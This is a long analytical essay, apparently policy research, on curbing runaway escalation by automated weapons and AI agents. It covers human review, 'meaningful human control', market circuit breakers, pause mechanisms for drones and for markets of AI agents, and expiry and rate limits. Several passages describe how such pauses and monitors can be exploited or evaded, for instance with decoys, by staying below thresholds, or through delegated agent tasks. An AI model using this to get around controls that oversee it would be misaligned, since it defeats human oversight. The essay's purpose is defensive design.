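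The US military may be unable to tell how well its reviewers catch the software's errors. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Checking matters because in American military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts, Tech Brew reports. Newer versions may do better.

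Banks have a similar problem with software agents that need human approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse, and testing whether reviewers notice planted errors, which the system blocks before they have any effect. An army could do the same, but it would need to plant many errors. A reviewer who catches all of 5 planted errors might still miss almost half of real ones, while one who catches all of 60 probably misses fewer than 5%.

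### What counts as meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard than just having a person present. The term entered international debate on autonomous weapons in 2014, and states have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four proposals. Those from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross all require a person to be able to intervene. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, instead asks for informed decisions, a well-tested weapon and trained operators.

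DiNapoli agrees with the think tank on this point. He considers a duty to intervene unrealistic because at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that can fire faster than anyone could step in. He would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", because even a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop. He calls control meaningful if people can understand the system and shape its outcomes. They can do this when designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another.

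This works well for C-RAM because its designers can test it against many kinds of shell, and destroying a shell gives the enemy little new reason to attack. It works much less well when two automated forces meet. Neither side can test its system against the other's, so extra testing cannot make up for being unable to intervene. DiNapoli's example of supervision, in which an officer corrects a drone swarm after seeing what it did, also assumes that the correction arrives within the intervention window.

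*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises a standard by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that deals better with changing circumstances. It has two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, investigators could trace every attack to the leaders who wrote the red lines. But the drones would fail the first condition as soon as the leaders had good reason to stop and the attacks continued.

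Some military researchers think requiring human control asks too much. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them until they meet that requirement. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead. The objection is strongest against requiring a human to approve every shot. A commander could leave single shots to the machine, at some risk to civilians, and still have to approve each escalation.

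The United States rejects human control as an international standard and instead speaks of making sure that machines carry out commanders' intentions. DiNapoli argues that this amounts to control under another name. He also identifies a gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not cover software that only recommends targets. At a demonstration in 2020, one system gathered data, another produced target coordinates and a third matched targets with weapons. The directive applied to none of them because none was legally a weapon, although together they carried out most of the steps leading to an attack.

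### Letting people back into the loop

In their Lieber Institute article, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect armies to use fully autonomous weapons whatever the outcome of this debate. They propose designing these weapons so that a commander can step back in and override them. Since people tend to doubt themselves when a machine disagrees, armies would have to encourage officers to use this power. But Jensen and Sharp also want to penalise officers who intervene wrongly, unless what the officer knew at the time justified the intervention.

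Their exception is important, but penalties could still discourage people from acting. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability m that an attack is a mistake. Stopping a correct attack brings a penalty S, and allowing a mistaken one brings a penalty A. An officer who cares only about penalties will stop the attack if

m × A > (1 − m) × S, which means m > S/(S + A).

If a mistaken attack does ten times as much harm as a missed target, and the penalties reflect that, the officer should stop any attack with more than a 9% chance of being a mistake. If the two penalties are equal, the officer stops an attack only when that chance exceeds 50%. If only interventions bring penalties, the officer never intervenes. Armies that adopt the Lieber Institute proposal would therefore have to examine failures to intervene as well. They could also treat officers who stop an attack more leniently than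 those who override the machine to start one.

Re-entry also requires a working link, so it would not be possible with drones that have no antenna.

### Blame without control

The person at a decision point can end up taking the blame for a system's failure, which protects everyone else involved. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system faced any known consequences.

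The ship had no AI weapon, but a targeting officer with 48 seconds to review each recommendation would be in a similar position. If a strike goes wrong, the officer's approval will be on record, and both the commander who set the pace and the company that designed the screen can cite it. A nominal reviewer may even make matters worse, because others take less care when they believe somebody is checking.

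Responsibility should therefore depend on what each person could change. The commander who assigns 600 targets to one reviewer should answer for how little time the reviewer has for each, and the designer should answer for what the screen shows. This requires records of who saw what and for how long. The American military apparently could not produce such records even for the use of AI in individual strikes. Where an army cannot give a reviewer real control, it would be more honest to classify the weapon as autonomous and judge it by the rules for autonomous weapons.

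### When the person is the one who escalates

A human decision point gives someone the chance to hold back, but it also lets an angry or frightened person approve an attack that a cautious program would have rejected. People start wars and make them worse. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. At My Lai, soldiers killed hundreds of civilians.

DiNapoli argues that people should stay involved because they can show mercy where the law does not require it. He imagines an autonomous drone following enemy fighters down a street. It fires as soon as the expected civilian deaths are low enough to be lawful, although there would have been no civilians a block further on. A person might have waited, but programmers could also make the software wait, so the example supports human judgement less strongly than he suggests. His argument is more persuasive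 for situations that nobody foresaw.

Armies can reduce the danger from human anger by requiring human approval only for escalation. Software could then hold fire, withdraw or respond with less force without asking anyone, and no single officer could make it strike harder than its standing limits allow. The number of people who decide also matters. If ten successive escalations each need approval, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting it, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 11%. If the same furious leader decides every time, the chance could stay close to 80%.

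Giving successive decisions to different people with different sources of information would bring the real odds closer to the calculated odds. It would also slow the response, a delay that matters much more for intercepting a missile than for bombing a city. None of this would stop a government that wants a larger war, because its leaders can replace officials who refuse.

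## Circuit breakers: automatic pauses

Unlike a human decision point, a circuit breaker stops automated action first and has people decide afterwards whether it should resume. It can therefore work even when an exchange moves too fast for anyone to follow. Its designers have to decide beforehand what to measure, what level starts the pause, what has to stop, how long the pause lasts, and who may restart the action and on what evidence.

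Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and their records provide nearly all the evidence on how well these rules work.

### The American rules

The US market-wide rule is based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange holds an auction to find a price at which trading can resume, so nobody has to judge whether the panic is over.

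A separate rule keeps the price of each share within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, a sudden jump can trigger a pause but a slow slide may not, whereas the market-wide rule responds to a large fall at any speed.

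Finding workable thresholds took decades, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote for the SEC. The first version of the rule followed the crash of October 1987 and paused trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a set number of points. The lower threshold was 250 points, then about 12% of the index. Share prices later rose much faster than the thresholds. When the rule first stopped trading, on 27 October 1997, the threshold of 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the index dropped another 200 points and reached the next threshold, which closed the market for the day.

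SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. Those levels proved too high for the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without setting off a market-wide halt. Regulators approved the current levels in 2012.

A military threshold could go out of date in the same way. Twelve attacks in an hour might signal a crisis between two forces with 50 drones each, but be normal if each had 5,000.

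### China's four-day rule and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016 and suspended it on the evening of 7 January. A rise or fall of 5% in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when shares traded for only 13 minutes. The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump, but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*.

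The two thresholds were too close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so immediately. The American market had much the same problem in October 1997.

This rush to act before a halt is called the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose an investor expects to lose 4% if a halt traps them and 1% if they sell now at a poor price. Selling makes sense once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Each sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises that chance for everyone else. Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar follows the same logic.

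Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe another way for a tight threshold to backfire. In their model, some investors sell early in case everybody needs cash later. If that need never arises, they have sold unnecessarily. A tight circuit breaker stops the price from falling far, which limits what early sellers can lose and so encourages more investors to sell early. A tight threshold still works best in the model when a later rush for cash is fairly likely, while a loose one works best when many investors need to sell immediately.

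The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Studies of price limits on single shares reached no consensus, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015). One study in Taiwan found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model of market-wide halts that predicts a magnet effect. They compared it with trading data for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The model predicts these changes, but bad news could also cause them without any threshold nearby.

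The MWCB Working Group reached the opposite conclusion about the 7% and 13% thresholds, on weaker grounds. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and then reversed before reaching 7%. But between the start of the current single-share rule and the report, the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, and on the other four it reached 7%. These five days, all within the same fortnight, are too little evidence to settle the question either way.

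### Whether halts calm markets

Those four days, during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, are the only time the current American rule has halted the whole market:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

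The halts mostly worked. More than 9,000 shares stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Communication between exchanges was the weakest part. CME, which runs the futures market, had no automatic connection to the halt signal. Its staff waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that slipped through after the halts, but an army could not cancel a strike that had already happened.

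On all four days the index fell further after the halt. The MWCB Working Group argues that the halts still calmed the market, because prices moved less from second to second once trading resumed. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, likewise reports that after the halts selling pressure eased and prices reflected information better.

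Exchanges were involved in both studies, and they have an interest in showing that their rules work. A more basic problem is that a halt begins when the market is most volatile, so it would often calm down anyway. Nobody can know what would have happened on 9 March without the halt. Hui Chen, who led the research on the dark side of circuit breakers, told Vereckey that the data showed no obvious sign of the market breaking down as it neared the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the pauses. He would rather have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading than rely on the size of a fall.

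*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that China's automatic trading halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

South Korea has much more experience with these pauses. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI share index falls more than 8%. On 6 November 2026 it did so for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It had done so only six times before 2026, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). Losses eased after the halt on 9 March, but after a halt in June the index went on to fall almost 10%. A 20-minute pause could not remove investors' doubts, which lasted for months, that spending on AI would pay off.

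Korea also has a rule that pauses only automated trading. When an index future has been down at least 5% for a full minute, the exchange suspends program trading (orders placed by software) for five minutes, while people can continue to trade (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). By late July, the exchange had used this "sidecar" on the KOSPI 43 times in 2026, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that share prices often kept plunging until the full halt took effect. Pausing the software does little if people also want to sell. Similarly, pausing autonomous weapons in a war might stop runaway escalation between machines, but it wouldn't stop governments that want to fight.

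### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes that arms treaties require a circuit breaker in all military AI. An "escalation metric" would combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

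The proposal acknowledges the main objection to it, which is that an aggressor might reach its goals without triggering the pause, while the pause holds back the defender. Under the proposal, the metric would be designed to register subtler forms of aggression, and defenders could respond in proportion. The proposal accepts that defenders might still lose some ground in order to avoid a wider war. A government that expected to lose that ground might not accept this tradeoff.

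The metric also suits slow escalation better than fast, because new fronts and extra combatants take days to appear. Two swarms already facing each other could destroy a great deal in minutes without any new troops, fronts or weapons. Detecting a flash war requires a metric that changes within seconds, such as the number of attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each guard a shared border with automated drones, and both install the same circuit breaker:

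| Part | US market-wide rule | Border drones |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Engagements by both sides in ten minutes |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | 12 |
| What stops | All share trading | Attacks across the border |
| What continues | Preparation for the reopening | Surveillance, recalling drones, shooting down incoming drones |
| Length | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | 30 minutes, or less if a commander confirms a real attack |
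| Restart | Automatic, by auction | A commander's order, after checking a second source |

An engagement here is any shot at the other side's forces, including one at an incoming drone. The pause continues until a commander orders otherwise, because an automatic restart could resume the fighting before anyone understood it. Recalls are similar to order cancellations under the Korea Exchange's rules, which let traders on the country's second share market cancel orders during a halt.

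The line between self-defence and attack matters most. Shooting down a drone over one's own territory gives the other side little reason to retaliate. If the software also counted a strike on the drone's launch site as self-defence, both sides could keep striking each other throughout the pause. The pause also works only if the system obeys it.

To choose the threshold, suppose that ordinary friction produces two engagements every ten minutes on average, at random. In a runaway, the number starts at two and doubles every ten minutes. Counting separate ten-minute periods gives these results:

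| Threshold | False pauses from ordinary friction | Engagements before the pause in a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58 a year | 14 |
| 12 | 1 in 14 years | 26 |
| 20 | Practically none | 50 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 removes almost all the false pauses but allows 12 more engagements. Raising it to 20 allows another 24, with little further benefit. Real clashes come in bursts, so false pauses would be more common than in the table, and the two sides would need records of quiet periods to set the threshold well. The benefit of automation is clearest in a faster runaway. With one engagement every five seconds, the twelfth would come within a minute, whereas the officers in the earlier example needed 20 minutes to stop anything.

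**A false alarm.** A's radar software mistakes a flock of geese for drones and fires 12 interceptors at them. The pause begins before the software can order a strike on the place the "drones" came from. A's officers look at camera footage, see the geese and lift the pause. The pause kept A from attacking for half an hour, but A had no reason to attack in that time.

**A real attack.** B sends 40 drones at A's depots every ten minutes. A shoots down 80% of each wave, so eight get through. A's own drones need ten minutes to reach B's launchers. If A strikes back at once, its drones destroy the launchers just before the second wave, and A takes eight hits. If a commander confirms the attack and lifts the pause after ten minutes, A takes 16. If A waits out the full 30 minutes, it takes 32. The pause leads to extra hits in both cases, but most of the extra hits in the longer one come from the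 delay in lifting it. A commander with a second, independent sensor could probably decide sooner.

**One side could trigger the pause deliberately.** Suppose B flies 12 cheap decoys across the border and A shoots them down, which brings the count to the threshold and grounds A's attack drones. B's troops then seize a hill during the pause. B could also launch a real attack and rely on the pause to delay A's reply, much as the tight threshold in Bongaerts and colleagues' model protects early sellers from heavy losses.

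A could avoid this by counting only its own attacks, so that B's decoys would have no effect. But A's system would then have to attack 12 times before it stopped, even if it was already clear from B's attacks that the exchange was out of control. A could instead limit the pause to once a day, like the shorter American halts, but B could then use it up with decoys in the morning and attack in the afternoon.

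The threshold could also encourage strikes as the count approaches it. When the count stands at nine, a commander who wants to destroy a bridge may order the strike immediately, before the pause prevents it. The incentive is stronger if the pause is long or the commander expects to be worse off when it ends. It is weaker if both sides stop and can still defend themselves, because waiting then does little harm.

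### One-sided and mutual pauses

A can install a circuit breaker without B's agreement. A pause cuts A's response gain to zero, and if B's drones only react to A's, they soon have nothing to react to. A one-sided pause can therefore end a runaway escalation that neither side wants. It does not stop an opponent attacking for its own reasons, so A needs defences that let it survive until a commander decides what to do.

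A mutual pause also protects A against an opponent that would exploit A's restraint. It requires both sides to agree on what counts as an engagement, send and receive a signal quickly, and have a way to check that the other has stopped. Measurement is easy in markets because every exchange uses the same index. Two armies keep separate counts, and jamming or a missed explosion could leave A with a count of 12 engagements and B with 10.

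The two sides could agree that both pause whenever either side's count reaches 12, but then B could ground A's drones by reporting a false count. If the rule requires both counts to reach 12, neither side can force a pause alone, but a real runaway might continue while B's count lags. Delays also matter more than they did for CME. If an engagement occurs every five seconds, a one-minute delay in passing on the signal allows 12 more engagements, as many as it took to reach the threshold.

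A can keep the threshold for a one-sided pause secret, which makes it harder for B to trigger the pause on purpose or stay just below the threshold. A mutual pause, however, needs a threshold that both sides know.

Either kind would need practice. American exchanges and trading firms rehearse their market-wide halts, and a 2022 rule proposal described by the SEC requires exchanges to analyse and report on every halt. Opposing armies could test their own systems in private, but they would need a joint exercise to learn how the two systems pause together. That exercise could reveal more about each side's drones than either would want.

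### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Whoever runs a market in which AI agents trade with each other can stop them all at once, which no one can do in a war. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose circuit breakers as one layer of protection for such markets. They worry that a network of limited agents could together become able to do things that none of them can do alone.

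They suggest watching several quantities instead of one. A pause might follow a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would come in stages. The market might first charge particular agents more per transaction or limit how often they can act, and pause all non-essential activity only in a severe case. A small rise in fees also gives agents less reason to rush than a complete stop does.

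Share markets resume trading after a set time. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter condition, under which full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This avoids restarting a process that is still dangerous, but the standard of evidence has to be one that people can meet in a reasonable time. A full explanation of the Flash Crash took months, and a pause that long could amount to closing the market.

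Stopping a misbehaving agent may not be enough, because it may already have handed part of its work to other agents, which carry on after it stops. The proposal therefore calls for a record of every delegated task, so that overseers can interrupt the whole chain, and for a safe way to resume if the pause proves unnecessary. Some of the authority to stop agents might have to go to automated overseers, because people would be too slow, but a false alarm from an automated overseer could stop the whole market.

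Nobody appears to have published a direct test of such a circuit breaker in a market of AI agents, and the nearest evidence concerns other safeguards. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, describes how one agent's error can become another's trusted input and grow with each step. It lists circuit breakers among the remedies but reports results only on how agents are connected and whether they review each other's work. In one study, agents that shared a common pool of information were the most vulnerable to these cascades, while decentralised groups contained errors before they spread. Paliskara and colleagues' rule, which blocked an agent's order until the agent had read its messages, is a kind of pause and improved results, but it applied to every order, not just in emergencies.

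Circuit breakers would be easier to test properly with agents than with stock markets or armies. Researchers could run the same simulated market hundreds of times, with and without a circuit breaker, and introduce the same shock each time. They could also tell the agents the threshold in half of the runs. If only the agents that knew the threshold rushed to trade as the market approached it, that would be much clearer evidence of a magnet effect than the five days of March 2020.

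## Escalation controls: limits and response rules set in advance

Escalation controls apply from the start, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after a warning sign, when an exchange has already begun to grow. Some controls limit what a system may do, such as how long it can fight or how many targets it can attack. Others set how it responds to an attack. To be useful, they must still work when an opponent takes advantage of restraint and when sensors are wrong.

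### Weapons that outlast their war

Mines have been killing people after wars end for more than a century. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted away. China had been neutral in the war, but its delegation to the 1907 Hague peace conference reported that mines had killed 500 to 600 people on Chinese fishing and trading boats.

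The conference responded with the Eighth Hague Convention, which requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A similar rule for drones would ground them soon after they lost contact with their operators.

The rule has not kept live mines from drifting. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish navy divers disarmed a mine near the Bosphorus. Russia said that Ukrainian mines had broken their cables, and Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift. If the mine was still live, it did not meet the 1907 standard, whichever account was true.

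On land, the main expiry rule is in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The rule covers antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that works 99% of the time is enough to meet that limit, since 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

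Real failure rates can be much higher than designers expect. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed American mine use in the 1991 Gulf War, which included about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 mines that hadn't self-destructed. A contractor clearing one part of Kuwait found well over a thousand. Their batteries had probably run out by then, but clearance teams still have to treat such mines as live.

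The battery is the more reliable mechanism because it runs out even if other parts fail, whereas self-destruction requires a working timer, fuse and charge. A drone that falls when it runs out of fuel has the same advantage over one that relies on software to end its mission. Fleets that recharge and repair themselves, like those in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, would lose this protection and depend on software alone to stop.

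### Orders that lapse unless someone renews them

Orders can be set to expire, just as weapons can. If a fleet's orders to attack lapsed after 72 hours unless a government renewed them, the fleet would stop by default instead of fighting until someone stopped it. That could help leaders who want to end a slow conflict but fear looking weak, because they could let the orders lapse without announcing a retreat.

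Renewal could become a mere habit. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. It would be harder to sign a renewal without thinking if the signer had to state on the form the war's current aim and what the last 72 hours had achieved.

An opponent who knows when the orders lapse might wait until then to attack. The government can avoid a gap by deciding whether to renew the orders a day before they lapse. It can also let only the authority to attack lapse, so that if jamming blocked a renewal, the fleet would stop attacking but could still shoot down incoming weapons.

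### What the Pentagon requires when time runs out

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to complete each engagement within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. A drone that has lost its communications link cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

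The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could comply while letting a weapon operate for a month across a whole province. It also doesn't limit the number of engagements, so a fleet could finish each attack on time and immediately start another. It excludes mines, which are the longest-lasting automated weapons, and cyber capabilities, which are the fastest.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It requires senior officials to review and approve most of them before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving out the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for limits on waivers of these reviews.

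The time-and-area rule above is from the directive's 2023 text, which may have changed in 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. In a public letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would manage the risks if an update shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

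Under the memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier therefore could not keep control of an expiry date, though a commander could.

Congress may put stricter requirements into law. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would require a way to intervene in an operation or end it, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could reveal limits that do not work.

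Someone also has to check that systems obey their limits. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, in which three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey is too small to represent the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

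### Limits on area, number, rate and target

Each kind of limit depends on the system measuring something correctly, and each gives an opponent something to exploit:

| Limit | What the system must measure | How an opponent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Its own clock | Wait until the weapons expire |
| Area | Its own position | Attack from just outside the boundary |
| Number of engagements | Its own shots | Use up the allowance with decoys |
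| Rate | Its own shots and clock | Attack in waves too large to answer |
| Type of target | What each object is | Disguise weapons as something else |

Limits on duration, number and rate work even if the system is completely wrong about the enemy. A drone that mistakes geese for aircraft still runs out of permitted shots. Area limits are nearly as reliable, although false satellite navigation signals could give a drone the wrong position.

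A limit on rate can stop exponential growth even if only one side adopts it. In the earlier exchange, each reply is 1.1 times as large as the last and replies come every ten seconds, so after 20 minutes they are about 93,000 times the size of the first act. If A never replies with more than ten times the size of the first act, the exchange reaches that limit after about four minutes. From then on, A's replies stay at 10 times the size of the first act and B's at 11. The total damage after 20 minutes is about a thousandth of what it would have been without the limit.

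The limit works because B only reacts to A. If B attacks with a force of 50 whatever A does, the limit still holds A's response to 10. A should therefore limit its attacks but not its interceptions, so that its defences are not switched off during a large wave from B. A commander also needs the authority to raise the limit.

Limits on the type of target are the least reliable because they depend on the system recognising objects, which is where it is most likely to be wrong. They work best when a target has a clear signature. For example, the Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Few civilian objects near a battlefield give off the same signal as an air-defence radar, though an enemy can switch its radar off.

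Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. An article in Just Security describes a case in which a swarm arrives 20 minutes later and the tanks have scattered. The swarm might then search the area for individual tanks that it classifies as part of the same formation, but nobody has judged whether those tanks are the right ones. The directive does not settle whether this is allowed. A designer could settle it by making the authorisation lapse once the formation breaks up, though this would let some tanks escape.

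The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests two ways a target limit can fail. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the Russian drones had learned to attack fuel canisters. That category was much too broad because civilians also need fuel, and Moffett thinks that treating every canister as a target is probably a war crime. He also writes that one drone misjudged its flight path and exploded near the three people it killed, so even a perfect list of permitted targets would not have protected them.

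### A speed limit for computer viruses

A rate limit can also work without recognising an attack. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard observed that a computer infected with a fast-spreading virus tries to contact as many different machines as it can. A healthy computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, and seldom contacts more than about one new machine per second.

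Williamson's throttle keeps a short list of recent contacts, for example five, and lets the computer reach those freely. Requests to contact any other machine join a queue, and the throttle releases one per second. This hardly affects normal use, but a virus that tries to contact 400 new machines a second reaches only one a second, so it spreads far more slowly. Williamson and Jamie Twycross later tested a version that also stopped a program when its queue grew too long, and this version halted real viruses in less than a second.

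The throttle limits only new contacts. An automated force could likewise keep engaging opponents who are already attacking it, but limit how often it opens fire on new sites. That would slow the spread of a conflict while preserving most of the force's ability to defend itself.

An attacker who knows about the throttle can write a virus that spreads slowly enough to pass through it, but the slower spread may give people time to respond. A false alarm does little harm because the throttle only delays an unusual but legitimate burst of activity, unless the queue grows long enough to trigger the rule that stops the program.

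The throttle mainly protects other people's computers. If half of all computers had one, a fast virus would still spread about half as quickly as before, and the computers with a throttle would be nearly as exposed as those without. In a conflict between two armies, a throttle benefits its owner more directly, because an opponent that receives fewer attacks has fewer to respond to.

### Endless retaliation after one mistake

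Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for answering an opponent. It starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, two sides choose whether to attack:

| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
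| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two strict tit-for-tat players can stay at peace indefinitely if neither makes a mistake. If A attacks by accident in round 1, B retaliates in round 2 while A copies B's earlier restraint. In round 3, A retaliates while B holds fire, and the attacks keep alternating without end. Each side now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, even though each is only responding to the other. A second mistake might restore peace or leave both sides attacking in every round.

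False alarms are worse because they only add attacks. If each side's sensors report an imaginary attack in 5% of quiet rounds, two strict players are each attacking in over 90% of rounds by round 50, and eventually in all of them.

### How much to forgive

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version of tit-for-tat, which always answers restraint with restraint but lets some attacks go unanswered. In their simulation of evolving strategies, strict tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started, and then the generous version replaced it.

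Let q be the chance that A forgives an attack. If B attacks once and then returns to peace, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. In the next, A retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs B 3. The attack does not pay if

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 1/3.

If B attacks in every round, it gets 5 when A forgives and 1 when A retaliates, or 1 + 4q on average. When q ≤ 1/2, this is no better than the 3 it would get from peace. The stricter of the two conditions sets the limit, so A can safely forgive up to one attack in three.

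When two players both follow this rule, each answers an attack with probability 2/3, so the average response gain is 2/3. An accident leads to two retaliations on average and has about a 2% chance of leading to ten or more. With the 5% rate of false alarms, each side attacks in about 9% of rounds in the long run.

The safe amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If T is the payoff for attacking a restrained opponent, R for mutual peace, P for mutual attack and S for being the only victim, then q can be no higher than the smaller of

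1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

If war becomes much more painful, with P = −5 and S = −7, A can forgive up to 80% of attacks, because its few responses hurt B enough to deter it. Automation that makes fighting less painful leaves less room for forgiveness. If B valued a successful attack at 7 instead of 5, it would gain 4 from a single attack and lose at most 3, so even strict tit-for-tat would not deter it.

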